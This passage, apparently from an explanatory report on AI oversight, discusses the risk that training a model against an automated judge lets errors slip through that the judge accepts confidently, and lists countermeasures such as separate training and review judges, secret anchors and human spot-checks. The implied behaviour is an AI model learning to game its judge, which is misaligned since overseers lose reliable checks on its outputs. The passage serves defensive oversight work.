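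A search found no study of either method that measures the error rate among accepted outputs before and after training a model against the judge. An overseer can reduce the risk by using different judges for training and review, keeping the anchors secret, and using recent outputs from the current model to set the threshold. People also need to check a random sample of accepted outputs, because otherwise they will never see the errors the judge was confident about.
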